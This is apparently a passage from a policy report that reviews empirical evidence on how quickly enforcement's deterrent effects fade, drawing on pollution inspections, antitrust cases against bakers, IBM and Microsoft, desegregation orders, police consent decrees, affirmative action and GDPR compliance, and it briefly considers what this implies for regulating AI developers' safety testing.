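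*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that sulphur dioxide concentrations at the plants fell by 25 to 27 per cent during the inspections. Pollution started to rise when the inspectors left and was back at its old level within about two months. The plants had relied on short-term measures that also reduced their electricity output, and afterwards they ran harder than before.

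Pollution returned sooner at plants that answered to the central government than at plants that answered to the city, possibly because city officials, who had just been inspected themselves, kept some pressure on the plants they controlled. Karplus and Wu (2021) report in a research brief that letting citizens file complaints during the inspections had no long-run benefit.

The size of the fall in emissions is less certain than its short duration, because plants may adjust their readings as well as their emissions. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO₂ emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond compared measurements at power plants with satellite data and found that the two agreed less well where the legal limit had tightened most.

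These inspections resembled the short, rotating crackdowns that Sherman recommended to the police. But unlike the drivers in Rajasthan, a power plant manager could see that the inspectors had gone and had little reason to expect them back soon.

### Slow fading and immediate reversion

The deterrent effect of enforcement faded at both the paper mills and the power plants, but it took a year or more at the mills and only weeks at the power plants. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, note that factories can usually change their compliance with water pollution rules quickly, through training, maintenance and day-to-day operations. The mills could therefore have slipped back within weeks too, so equipment doesn't explain why the effect lasted longer there. Mill operators probably kept complying because the regulator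 could still see every reported violation, and they weren't sure that it would ignore the next one.

The power plants and the US counties faced less uncertainty, because they knew when somebody was checking and had little reason to think that polluting at other times had become riskier. Conduct of this kind depends on whether anyone is watching at that moment, not on how long ago the last penalty was, so a half-life is the wrong measure for it.

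A regulator can slow the first kind of decline by fining someone again, which may be fairly cheap. Shimshack and Ward reason that a threat costs the regulator money only when a company violates and the regulator has to carry it out. Threatening a company that violates once in ten years therefore costs about a tenth as much as making the same threat to one that violates every year. They estimate that an additional sanction for water pollution prevents ten times as many violations if the regulator aims it at infrequent violators.

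Higher fines would do much less to help with counties that clean up only one day in six. They might widen the gap between those days and the rest, since it was largest in the counties closest to a penalty. The regulator would have to change when and how it measures pollution, which a later section discusses.

An AI developer could respond in either way. After a rival receives a large fine, it might test its models more thoroughly for a year or two, as the paper mills did with their wastewater. Or it might postpone a risky training run only until an investigation ends. If a developer runs a safety test only on the version of a model it submits to a regulator, the test can miss problems in other versions, just as an air monitor with a published schedule can miss pollution at other times.

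The more encouraging result from the paper mills depends on conditions that regulators of AI may lack. Each mill's monthly pollution figure could be checked against a numerical limit, and employees who falsified the figure risked prison. Compliance with AI safety duties is seldom so easy to measure. The mills also seem to have learned mainly about their own regulator, since Shimshack reports evidence that enforcement's deterrent effect stops at the state border. A fine from California's attorney general might therefore make developers more careful about California's rules without changing what they expect from New York or Washington.

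## Price-fixing prosecutions and the IBM and Microsoft cases

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices and forbids a dominant company to shut out rivals by unfair means. Companies don't file monthly reports of these offences, as paper mills do of their pollution, so economists have to use prices, profits and the number of competitors to infer whether a prosecution has a lasting effect. Those also change for many other reasons. As a result, there is little evidence on how long the effects last, and researchers have sometimes read too much into it.

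### The price of bread

Block, Nold and Sidak (1978), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, studied white bread in 20 large US cities between 1965 and 1976. Bread suited the study because bakers often fixed its price, one loaf is much like another, and the government published the prices of both bread and its ingredients. To measure the markup, they took the retail price of a one-pound loaf, subtracted the cost of the flour, sugar, oil and dried milk in a standard recipe and an estimate of energy and labour costs, and divided the remainder by the retail price.

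In the year after the Justice Department filed a price-fixing case against a city's bakers, the markup there fell by about 4.6 percentage points. Markups also fell in other cities in the same region, though by less. Bakers who had only heard about a case apparently concluded that their own risk had risen, as the paper mills did when a regulator fined a neighbouring mill.

Fines averaging 0.31 per cent of a defendant's annual sales can hardly have deterred them, and nobody in the 17 government cases went to prison. Settling private class actions cost much more, an average of 2.87 per cent of annual sales and nearly 20 per cent in Arizona. A 1966 change to court rules had made it easier to bring these suits, in which one lawsuit covers all the customers who overpaid, and US antitrust law lets those customers claim three times their losses.

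Block and colleagues therefore split their data at around 1970, when class actions were becoming a threat to bakers. Government cases had no detectable effect on markups in neighbouring cities before then, but lowered them by about three percentage points afterwards. Nearly all the class actions followed a government case, so prosecutions seem to have worked mainly by alerting private lawyers that there was money to claim.

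The Supreme Court made class actions harder to bring in 1974, when it required the plaintiff in one case to notify more than two million people individually. Block and colleagues reported in a 1980 version of the study that tests around that ruling also suggested class actions had a deterrent effect of their own. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, has recorded $96 billion in payments by companies in US price-fixing cases, including $55 billion from class actions. Prosecutions may therefore deter less when courts restrict private suits, even if the government prosecutes as often as before.

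Dilmé and Garrett cite the bread study as evidence of residual deterrence, but it can't show how long the effect lasted. Its statistical model uses year-to-year changes in the markup and includes an effect for each case in only one year. A markup that fell and stayed down would therefore produce much the same estimate as one that fell and rose again a year later. Some of the cases were probably still in court during that year, and defendants may cut prices at that stage simply to reduce the damages they will owe.

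Even the initial fall is in doubt. In 1988 the economist Newmark pointed out that the quality of the bread in the government's figures had changed during the period, and that the markup also depended on how grocers set their prices. When he allowed for both, the deterrent effect disappeared, according to *A Reexamination of the Profitability of Price Fixing Using Stock Price Movement* (Detre and Golub, 2004).

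### Prices after an indictment

Sproul (1993), in *Antitrust and Prices*, followed prices for longer, in 25 price-fixing cases from 1973 to 1984. Prices gradually rose by about 7 per cent over the four years after the indictment. Sproul suggested that the penalties were too lenient, or that prosecutors were also punishing agreements that had made companies more efficient. The first explanation fits his finding that harsher penalties were associated with lower prices.

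Detre and Golub noticed that many conspiracies had ended as much as three years before the press first reported an investigation or indictment. If prices had already dropped by then, a study that starts at the indictment would miss the drop and record only the recovery. Sproul's 7 per cent rise could then be deterrence wearing off, although rising costs or the loss of an efficient arrangement could also explain it. *Deterrence Effects of Korean Antitrust Enforcement on Producer Prices and Profit Margins* (Feinberg and Park, 2014) interprets his result more cautiously, as no significant effect on prices.

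Feinberg and Park's study is the most useful one on how long the effects of a case last. They matched Korean price-fixing and bid-rigging cases to producer prices in 288 categories of goods and services, and estimated separate effects for the first year after a case, years two to five, and years six to ten. From 2000, when Korean enforcement was becoming stricter, prices were between 3.4 and 6.3 per cent lower in the year after a case, depending on the model. They found no lasting effect. Over the whole period from 1990 to 2013, even the first-year effect was too weak to detect. Feinberg had also found a short-lived effect in earlier work on German and European Union cases.

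The evidence from the Korean companies' accounts is less clear. Return on assets fell temporarily at the companies the regulator had acted against, and by a smaller amount at others in the same industry, which suggests some general deterrence. But gross profit margins at those other companies rose, and operating margins showed no effect.

Detre and Golub looked at share prices instead. They studied 31 instances between 1981 and 2001 in which a company traded on a US exchange was later convicted or pleaded no contest. The shares lost an average of 3.4 per cent relative to the market when news of the investigation or indictment broke. In 27 of the 31, they returned to their old level within 300 trading days, often within weeks. A 2001 study by Thompson and Kaserman had found the same for 85 per cent of companies between 1962 and 1980. Both pairs of researchers took a recovery to mean that the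 company had gone back to price-fixing, or that shareholders expected it to, and concluded that enforcement had little lasting effect.

The recoveries in share prices don't show that the companies went back to fixing prices, because share prices fluctuate so much. Suppose a share permanently loses 3.4 per cent of its value and then moves randomly by about 2 per cent a day. It has roughly a 90 per cent chance of touching its old level at least once in 300 trading days. A recovery rate of 85 or 87 per cent is therefore about what we would expect even if none of the companies ever fixed prices again.

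### Lasting competition without lasting fear

Crandall and Winston (2003), in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, reviewed the research available at the time and found little evidence that antitrust cases had done much to deter violations or help consumers. Babina and co-authors (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in a large study of Justice Department lawsuits between 1971 and 2018 in industries that serve local customers. They compared the states that a lawsuit targeted with states where the same industry was not targeted. They estimate that a lawsuit permanently raised employment in the industry by 5.4 per cent and business formation by 4.1 per cent. Wages also rose.

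Prices can stay low after a price-fixing prosecution even if the deterrent effect is temporary. Suppose three bakeries in a town fix prices until the government sues them. Fear of another lawsuit stops them for two years, then wears off. If nothing else has changed, they start fixing prices again. But if a fourth bakery has opened in the meantime, it can undercut any new agreement, so prices may stay low even though the other three are no longer afraid.

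In the expected-penalty calculation, a prosecution deters by raising p, the perceived probability of a penalty, which falls again as the case recedes into the past. A new competitor reduces g, the gain from breaking the law, for as long as the competitor survives. Babina and co-authors' results show a lasting change in the targeted industries, but not whether managers still worried about the Justice Department.

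The benefits may also depend on the type of case. Amorim Cabaço and Ravn (2025), in *Antitrust, Market Power, and U.S. Macroeconomic Outcomes*, compiled more than 6,300 federal cases since the 1950s and found that more antitrust activity was associated with lower markups. But criminal cases and civil cases about business conduct were also associated with less investment and lower output across the economy, while merger cases were associated with more of both. This seems to conflict with Babina and co-authors' findings on employment, but one study covers listed corporations and the other covers local industries. Neither study can fully rule out that enforcers chose their targets for reasons related to how those industries were about to develop.

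Many settlements leave the same competitors in place. In June 2026 the Justice Department and 17 states settled with three egg producers they had accused of coordinating bids to raise a published price (Greenberg Traurig, *DOJ and States Settle Egg Price-Fixing Allegations With Civil Conduct Remedies*, 2026). The proposed terms would last five years. After that, unless new competitors have entered the market, the main restraint on these producers will be fear of another case.

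### IBM after 1982

The law professor Tim Wu has argued, in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) and elsewhere, that the cases against IBM and Microsoft achieved more than their legal outcomes suggest. He thinks having a "policeman at the elbow" made each company hesitate to crush small rivals, some of which then grew large enough to survive. If he is right, even a temporary restraint can have permanent effects.

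IBM dominated the computer industry when the Justice Department sued it for monopolisation in January 1969. The trial began in 1975 and was still unfinished in January 1982, when William Baxter, President Reagan's antitrust chief, dropped the case as "without merit". Amorim Cabaço and Ravn found that, around 1980, US antitrust enforcement shifted from business conduct cases, like the one against IBM, to mergers.

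Wu's best evidence concerns software. IBM had included programs and technical support in the price of its machines, which left independent software companies little to sell. In June 1969, five months after the lawsuit, IBM announced that it would charge separately for most of these programs and services. Former IBM managers have recalled that the company's lawyers pushed for the change on antitrust grounds. IBM's programming costs were also rising, which gave it a commercial reason to charge for software, so it might have made the change later anyway. After the change, an independent software industry grew up that IBM could not have eliminated by returning to its old pricing.

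Wu's other example is the IBM personal computer of 1981. IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and let Microsoft sell that system to other manufacturers. Wu attributes these choices to IBM's caution during its antitrust trial. But the team that designed the machine had only about a year to do it, which is reason enough to buy parts from outside. Jack Sams, who dealt with Microsoft for IBM, gave another reason that was unrelated to antitrust. Programmers had sued IBM for stealing their work, and to avoid more such suits, IBM preferred not to have its own staff handle other people's code.

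IBM became more assertive after 1982. In 1983 it announced that it would stop supplying source code for new software. Customers and rivals had used IBM's source code to adapt its products. In 1987 it introduced personal computers with a proprietary internal design and demanded royalties from companies that wanted to copy it. Compaq and eight other manufacturers responded with a competing standard, and IBM's design never dominated the market.

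This might mean that IBM's caution took up to five years to wear off. It might equally mean that cheap copies of its computers had become a serious threat by 1987, giving IBM more to gain from shutting them out. IBM was also still under a 1956 consent decree from an earlier case, whose last provisions ended only in 2001, and in 1984 it had promised the European Commission that it would share technical information with competitors. Whatever the reason, the attempt came too late, because by 1987 IBM's rivals could survive without its restraint.

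### Microsoft after 2011

In May 1998 the Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, chiefly by obstructing Netscape's web browser. A judge ordered the company's break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned that order the next year but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. A consent decree followed in November 2002.

The decree prohibited Microsoft from punishing computer manufacturers that promoted rival software. It also required Microsoft to give other developers the technical information needed to make their products work with Windows. Three outside experts with access to Microsoft's source code monitored compliance. Most of the decree was due to expire in 2007, but the court extended it until May 2011, largely because Microsoft had been slow to produce usable documentation.

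Wu argues that without the case Microsoft could have done to Google what it did to Netscape. More than nine in ten people used its Internet Explorer browser in the early 2000s, so it could have steered them towards its own search engine or made Google Search work badly. The decree helped Google at least once, in 2007, when Microsoft agreed to change Windows Vista after Google complained that it favoured Microsoft's tool for searching files on a computer.

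Google may not have owed its survival to the decree. In 2006 Microsoft made its own search engine the default for many users of a new version of Internet Explorer. The Justice Department didn't object, because users could easily switch. Google kept growing anyway, apparently because people preferred its results. Microsoft's failure in smartphones is even harder to attribute to legal caution, since it tried to compete there and lost.

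Bill Gates gave a different explanation for that failure in 2019, when he said that the antitrust case had distracted him and that Microsoft would otherwise have won the market that went to Google's Android. He has an obvious interest in blaming the lawsuit. If he is right, the case held Microsoft back by taking up its managers' time, and that effect should end soon after the case does, whereas a company that fears another case may stay cautious for much longer.

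The clearest lapse came in Europe. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show Windows users a browser choice screen for five years. From May 2011 to July 2012, about 15 million users of a Windows update didn't see it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on the company's own reports and took more than a year to act. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. The lapse began the same month the American decree expired, probably by coincidence. Microsoft seems more likely to have neglected the commitment, as a company might let a safety review lapse, than to have decided to break the law.

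Microsoft's more deliberate moves came later. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complained that upgrading to Windows 10 replaced people's chosen browser with Microsoft's. From 2017 Microsoft included its Teams messaging program in its Office packages, which led a rival, Slack, to complain to the European Commission in 2020. Tying a new product to a dominant one resembles what Microsoft did to Netscape. Yet over the same years it released Office for Apple's iPad and supported software that competed with Windows, probably because it now earned much of its money from cloud services and had less need to protect Windows.

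### How fast does it fade?

The best evidence on price-fixing is the Korean study, which suggests that most of the effect of enforcement on prices disappears within a year or two. What happened at the paper mills is roughly consistent with this, but the evidence is too imprecise to give a half-life. The American price studies contradict each other too much to confirm the Korean result or rule it out, and the bread study doesn't bear on it.

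At IBM and Microsoft, openly aggressive conduct returned between one and six years after the main American case or decree ended. That range comes from only two companies, and other authorities were still watching both. It also depends on which acts count as aggressive and on the doubtful assumption that fear of legal action had restrained the companies before.

How quickly a restraint fades matters less if rivals grow strong while it lasts, as IBM's did. Competition may not support AI safety duties in the same way. A new competitor makes price-fixing less profitable, but it can make skipping a safety test more profitable, because a developer gains more from releasing early when it has rivals to beat. A lawsuit that leaves the AI industry more competitive could therefore weaken a developer's reasons to be careful just as its fear of the regulator is wearing off.

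## Schools, police departments and employers after their legal duties ended

Researchers can date a school district's release from a desegregation order and compare the district with others still under orders, whereas nobody can say exactly when IBM or Microsoft stopped worrying about the Justice Department. Courts have also ended their supervision of police departments, and many employers have left a federal affirmative action programme when their government contracts ran out. School districts became more segregated again after their release, while many employers continued the changes the programme had pushed them to make.

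### School districts released from court orders

After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, federal courts ordered hundreds of districts to desegregate. Districts often did so by redrawing attendance zones or busing pupils to schools outside their neighbourhoods. Three Supreme Court rulings in the early 1990s made it easier for a district to leave court supervision if it had complied in good faith.

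Reardon, Grewal and colleagues (2012), in *Brown Fades*, studied more than 200 medium-sized and large districts that courts released from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. Segregation between schools grew gradually in these districts after their release, relative to districts still under court order. It grew most in the South, in elementary schools, and in districts that had been the least segregated before release.

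*The End of Court-Ordered Desegregation* (Lutz, 2011) also found a moderate increase in segregation. Lutz used an event study, which lines up districts by the year of their release and tracks what changes around it. Outside the South, Black pupils became more likely to drop out or attend private schools after a release. Lutz found no such change in the South, where Reardon and colleagues found the larger increase in segregation. The harm from a lapsed constraint may therefore be worst where the visible change is modest. Lutz also found evidence that white pupils returned to released districts, which may have offset some of the lost contact between the races.

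A later conference paper, *Educational Consequences of the End of Court-Ordered School Desegregation*, gives a more alarming comparison, but it is weaker evidence than the comparisons with districts still under court order. In 1972, 25 per cent of Black pupils in the South attended schools where more than 90 per cent of pupils belonged to minorities. In districts released between 1990 and 2011, the figure is now 53 per cent. The 1972 figure covers the whole South, while the later one covers only released districts. White pupils' share of public school enrolment has also fallen since 1972, so the percentage could have risen even if every district had spread its pupils evenly.

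Segregation in released districts might have changed differently from segregation elsewhere even without their release, since judges don't choose them at random. Even so, we would expect a gradual increase if the orders had been holding back a steady pressure. American neighbourhoods are segregated, so a district that sends each child to the nearest school will have segregated schools even if no official wants them. Segregation grew most in elementary schools, probably because they draw on smaller areas than high schools do.

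A district can also undo much of its desegregation plan at once. After its court order ended, Charlotte, North Carolina, redrew its school boundaries and assigned about half of its pupils to different schools. Billings, Deming and Rockoff (2014) compared children from the same neighbourhoods on opposite sides of a new boundary. Minority boys assigned to schools with more minority pupils later committed more crime, although the district had given those schools extra resources.

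Louisville, Kentucky, instead kept its school integration plan after a court released it from its desegregation order in 2000, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the plan's use of pupils' race was unconstitutional. The order had required the district to take race into account, but once it ended, the district had much less freedom to do so voluntarily. Some of the resegregation elsewhere may have happened because districts lost this freedom, rather than because they stopped wanting to integrate. The resegregation was also usually legal, because a released district could let its schools become more segregated as long as it didn't intend to discriminate. The increase in segregation is therefore not a count of violations, unlike the paper mill figure.

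### Police departments after federal supervision

A 1994 law lets the Justice Department sue a police department over a "pattern or practice" of misconduct. These cases often end in a consent decree with an independent monitor, who reports on whether the police department has adopted the required policies, training and supervision.

Pittsburgh signed the first of these decrees in 1997, for five years. Police officials and civil rights groups generally considered it a success, according to *Turning Necessities into Virtue* by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation. The institute partly credited an early-warning system that identified officers who needed corrective supervision. The court lifted most of the decree in 2002, after the police bureau had reached substantial compliance, which made Pittsburgh the first city where researchers could check whether the reforms would last.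 When the institute published a follow-up a few years later, the main reforms were still largely in place.

The longer record is less encouraging. In 2014 Bill Peduto, Pittsburgh's mayor, said the city could face a second decree. None followed, and Peduto, who had taken office that January, had some reason to stress the problems he had inherited. But the city would probably not have been discussing a second decree if it had fully kept up its reforms. An early-warning system can also keep listing officers long after supervisors have stopped acting on the lists.

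*On the Implementation of Pattern or Practice Police Reform* (Chanin, 2014) uses monitors' reports and interviews to examine police reform in Pittsburgh, Detroit, Washington, Cincinnati and Prince George's County, Maryland. All five departments eventually reached substantial compliance. Chanin later studied Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati after supervision ended, using data on citizen complaints, use of force and civil lawsuits, along with more interviews. He found that federal supervision could reduce misconduct, but the improvement did not reliably last after supervision ended.

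Three cities are too few to estimate a rate of decay. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of officers' behavior, because residents may complain more when they trust the department to listen. A monitor's departure can therefore change the number of complaints even if officers behave the same way.

Los Angeles signed a decree in 2001 after the Rampart scandal, in which members of an anti-gang unit had planted evidence and beaten suspects. The court extended it by three years in 2006 because the department had not finished the required changes, much as another court extended Microsoft's decree. Most of it ended in 2009 and the last obligations in 2013. Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009), from Harvard, studied the department while it was still under supervision. They found that serious uses of force had fallen and residents' opinion of the police had improved, though officers were also stopping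 many more people.

In 2020 the Los Angeles police department was investigating officers suspected of falsely recording people as gang members. That resembles the conduct the decree was meant to end, but one scandal in a force of about 10,000 is weak evidence of how officers behaved on average. The city also still had a civilian police commission and an inspector general, neither of which depended on the decree. If its reforms lasted better than Pittsburgh's, this continuing oversight is a likely reason.

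### Decrees that never took effect

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department agreed to consent decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis, where police officers had killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. Judges had not approved either decree when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing from both. It also closed investigations of several other departments and retracted the findings from those investigations.

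Neither decree had taken effect, and the evidence against the two departments was the same in May as in January. The government had changed its mind about acting on that evidence, so it would be misleading to call this fading.

A judge's approval makes such a reversal harder. In 2017 the first Trump administration asked for more time to review a decree that the previous administration had negotiated with Baltimore. The judge approved the decree anyway, and the city's police department then had to obey it regardless of the administration's view. A Justice Department that opposes a decree can't cancel it alone, but it can still put little effort into enforcing it or ask the judge to end it.

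Minneapolis was still bound by a separate court-enforceable agreement that it had made with Minnesota's human rights department in 2023, which had its own independent evaluator. Louisville's mayor promised to continue reforms and appoint a monitor locally, but a later mayor could drop that promise. Similarly, a new administration could drop a federal agency's settlement with an AI developer if a judge had not yet approved it, but a parallel settlement with a state would survive a change in federal policy.

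### Employers that kept going

The strongest evidence against constraints fading comes from companies that sold goods and services to the US government. Executive Order 11246, issued by President Johnson in 1965, required these federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination in employment. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace every year. The plan compared the number of minority workers in each type of job with the number who were qualified and available locally, and set goals and timetables for closing any gap. These duties ended when the company stopped being a contractor.

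Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used employers' annual workforce reports from 1978 to 2004. He focused on 36,030 workplaces that became subject to the order during this period and later stopped being subject to it, permanently as far as the data show. Before their first contract, the Black share of their employees followed the same trend as at workplaces that never had a contract. The share then began to rise, and after five years it was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract.

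Miller describes the growth as continuing at a similar pace, but that depends on which earlier period it is compared with. In his main estimates, the Black share rose by about 0.32 percentage points a year shortly before workplaces left the programme and 0.17 points a year afterwards, which matches the rate after a first contract. In a smaller group of workplaces observed every year around the change, growth did not slow, though that estimate is imprecise. Growth may therefore have slowed once the constraint ended, but the earlier gains did not reverse.

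Miller's evidence suggests that companies did not keep going because they hoped to win another contract. A company's racial make-up had no direct bearing on its chances, and Miller found no sign that workplaces with more Black employees were more likely to enter the programme. Companies might still have kept their hiring practices to avoid the cost of restarting them, but then those with good prospects of another contract should have persisted more than the rest. Miller found the same pattern at workplaces that later won another contract and workplaces that did not. The chance of winning a contract in the next year also fell from about 25 per cent after one year without one to 8 per cent after four, while the Black share of employees kept rising.

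Fear of punishment is an even less likely explanation. The agency that enforced the order reviewed only about 1 per cent of covered workplaces in 2004. By 2001 the government had barred just 43 companies from federal contracts for violating the order, about half of them for refusing to write a plan or hand over data. Once its contracts ended, a company no longer had to follow the order. It was still subject to the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination, but so were the companies in the comparison group.

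Other researchers have disputed the size of the effect. Kurtulus (2016), using one of the same datasets, estimated an immediate increase of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within four years of a first contract. Miller replies that Kurtulus's method compares current contractors with everyone else, including former contractors. If former contractors also changed permanently, the comparison understates the programme's effect. His objection is sound if the changes lasted, but the two studies disagree about whether they did.

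### Better ways to choose employees

Miller suggests that the order led companies to invest in "screening capital", meaning anything that helps them find and judge applicants. They might train recruitment specialists, develop skills tests or build relationships with schools and employment agencies. He adapted a model by the economist Edmund Phelps, in which an employer sees only an imperfect signal of how good each applicant is. If quality averages zero in both groups, the employer's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

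E[q | s] = ρs

where q is true quality, s is the signal and ρ is the signal's reliability, between 0 and 1. An unreliable signal pulls every estimate towards the average, so few applicants look outstanding.

Suppose that Black and white applicants are equally good, and that a company hires anyone whose estimated quality is at least one standard deviation above average. It has always recruited through its mostly white employees, so it judges white applicants with a reliability of 0.8 and Black applicants with 0.5. It then hires about 13 per cent of the white applicants and 8 per cent of the Black ones. (If it hired most applicants instead of a select few, poor information could favour Black applicants.)

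Now the order requires it to hire both groups at the same rate. The company could lower its bar for Black applicants to about 0.8 standard deviations, but it would expect the people it hired that way to be less productive. Or it could pay for a skills test that raises reliability to 0.9 for everyone, after which about 15 per cent of each group would clear the original bar. The order makes the test more valuable because the company must now find good Black applicants. When the order ends, the company has already paid for the test, and returning to its old methods would mean hiring less productive workers.

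Better hiring methods reduce the gain from breaking the rule, as the new bakery did in the previous section. The bakery's effect could end if it closed, but a company that would lose money by returning to its old hiring methods has a reason to keep the new ones even without a threat.

Evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Holzer and Neumark found that companies subject to the order used more screening methods than similar companies, especially formal methods such as job tests. Miller shows that the Black share of employees rises as a company grows, and earlier research had found that larger companies spend more time on screening. He doesn't claim that either pattern is causal. The American Economic Association (2017), in a summary of the study, cautioned that it is hard to know whether better screening is responsible. Managers may instead have dropped their prejudices after working with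 more Black colleagues, or new employees may have recommended friends, who then recommended others. Either effect could continue without the government.

### Police hiring under court order

Federal courts imposed racial hiring quotas on many police departments in the 1970s, after lawsuits over discrimination. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Miller and Segal (2012) estimated that affirmative action following such lawsuits raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. They found that these gains did not erode in the fifteen years after affirmative action ended. But in a 2008 version of the study, they reported that growth in Black employment fell significantly after plans ended, compared with departments whose plans continued.

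The lack of erosion is weak evidence that the constraint on hiring lasted, because police officers often stay for decades. Suppose a quota raises the Black share of a department from 10 to 15 per cent, and the Black share of new recruits returns to 10 per cent as soon as the quota ends. If the department replaces 5 per cent of its officers each year, nearly half of the gain will remain after fifteen years. A researcher who measured only the current workforce would find a half-life of more than thirteen years, even though the constraint on hiring disappeared immediately.

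Still, that example implies a fall of about 2.7 points, and Miller and Segal found none, so departments probably kept recruiting more Black officers than they had before the lawsuits, though not enough to keep raising the share. The private employers Miller studied provide stronger evidence that hiring changed. About half of the workplaces he followed were in retail, where staff turnover is high, so a return to the old hiring methods should have shown within a few years.

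### When the duty stays but its effect disappears

A constraint can leave lasting habits only if it first changes behaviour. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, studied the same executive order between 2001 and 2014, using records from 19 states, and found that it no longer had any effect. Becoming a contractor raised the minority share of employees by at most 0.65 per cent. The order also had no detectable effect at companies that employed far fewer minority workers than the local labour market would suggest, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result.

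Audits made no difference either. In the 1970s, researchers had found that Black workers made up a larger share of employees at contractors the government had audited than at other contractors. Audits later lost this effect, much as workplace safety inspections became less beneficial over the same decades. Amano-Patiño and colleagues attribute part of the audits' loss of effect to the enforcement agency, whose staff fell by 28 per cent between 2001 and 2010. In another version of the paper, they also report signs that audited companies complied with the law as written without changing whom they employed.

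Earlier research had reached a similar conclusion about the 1980s, when the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. Miller disagrees, and finds larger effects in that decade once he allows for persistence. If Miller is right about his period and Amano-Patiño and colleagues are right about theirs, companies that joined the programme before about 2000 changed their hiring and kept the changes, while those that joined later only learned to produce the paperwork. The older companies' persistence would then be little evidence of what a weakly enforced duty can achieve today.

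Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which ended the duty for every contractor at once. This is an imperfect test of Miller's findings because the revoking order also discouraged private diversity programmes that the administration considered illegal. A company that abandoned its recruitment practices afterwards may have been responding to this new threat rather than to the end of the duty.

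### Habits that pay for themselves

A desegregation plan takes effort both to set up and to maintain. A school district must keep redrawing zones or running buses for as long as its neighbourhoods are segregated, and parents who prefer a nearby school may object every year. A skills test also takes effort to set up, but a company with a good one then saves money by using it. The police reforms fall between these two. A better complaints system might spare a city some expensive lawsuits, but supervisors still have to confront colleagues, and the savings go to the city's budget rather than to them.

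How long a constraint applies probably matters too. Miller found that growth in the Black share of employees persisted more strongly at workplaces that had been contractors for longer. Time alone wasn't enough to make the effects last in schools, though, since many of the released districts had been under court orders for decades.

AI developers could face duties of both types. A developer required by law to test each model for dangerous capabilities may build software that runs the tests automatically. That software might also catch faults that would annoy customers, so engineers would have reasons to keep it after the law lapsed. A duty to delay a release until safeguards are ready is more like the bus routes, because each delay costs revenue and the pressure from rivals is just as strong the next time.

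Keeping the tests also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. A company gains by hiring a strong applicant it would have overlooked without a skills test, but an AI developer usually loses money by holding back a model that a safety test finds can help someone build a weapon.

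## Privacy enforcement against technology companies, from Facebook to ChatGPT

Privacy law is the closest precedent for the regulation of AI. It involves some of the same companies, agencies and law firms, and outsiders can rarely see what a company does with people's data, just as they can rarely see how an AI developer tests its models. Privacy regulators also brought some of the first cases against AI companies. Waning enforcement attention explains only some of the failures in privacy enforcement. Facebook allegedly broke its first privacy order within months, and a court or the regulator itself cancelled the two earliest decisions against AI companies described here.

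### Websites after May 2018

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to prepare. It requires them to limit the personal data they collect and share, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. It also affects how websites use outside vendors. When someone opens a news site, the browser also contacts companies that supply advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and often sends them an identifier for that person.

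Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used this traffic to see how websites reacted. Between 23 May and early December 2018, their software opened the home pages of more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times, as if from France, and recorded which vendors each page contacted. The software never clicked a consent button, so it recorded vendors that a site contacted without permission. Irish and Dutch regulators said this practice broke the rules.

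The average site contacted 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15 per cent. Most of the fall happened within a few days, and by the end of the year the average was back at its old level. Contact with advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24 per cent at first and was still 6 per cent below its old level in December. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that sites cut their connections to vendors after the GDPR took effect.

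Vendor use had grown by about 6 per cent in the year before the deadline, so the return to the old average overstates how much of the effect disappeared. If that growth had continued without the GDPR, the average site would have used about 15 vendors by December, which would mean roughly a fifth of the initial reduction remained. Assuming exponential decay, the effect had a half-life of about 11 weeks, compared with ten months or more at the paper mills. The half-life estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth, because Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the GDPR.

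By December, websites had restored only a third of their connections to the vendors they dropped in May. Most of the rebound came from new connections to other existing vendors, so a regulator that checked only whether sites had kept out the dropped vendors would have missed most of it.

Johnson and colleagues could explain only a small part of the rebound. Sites that installed tools for asking users' consent and then added vendors accounted for less than 2 per cent of it. Vendors that had left the market and come back accounted for another 2 per cent, and ordinary growth for perhaps a fifth. New services from existing vendors probably contributed too, but the researchers couldn't measure how much.

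They also suspect that weak enforcement played a part. No regulator fined anyone over these practices until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Paper mills had seen regulators fine neighbouring mills, but websites had faced only the threat of a fine, which they had more reason to doubt with each month that passed without one.

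Two patterns in the data fit this explanation. Sites used fewer vendors when people in the countries they served searched the web more often for information about the GDPR. Those searches peaked around the deadline and dropped quickly over the summer. The link was weaker where the regulator had a reputation for strictness, perhaps because sites there expected enforcement regardless of public attention. Johnson and colleagues warn that both measures are flawed, since searches reflect news coverage as well as fear of a fine, and the strictness ratings came from a 2008 survey.

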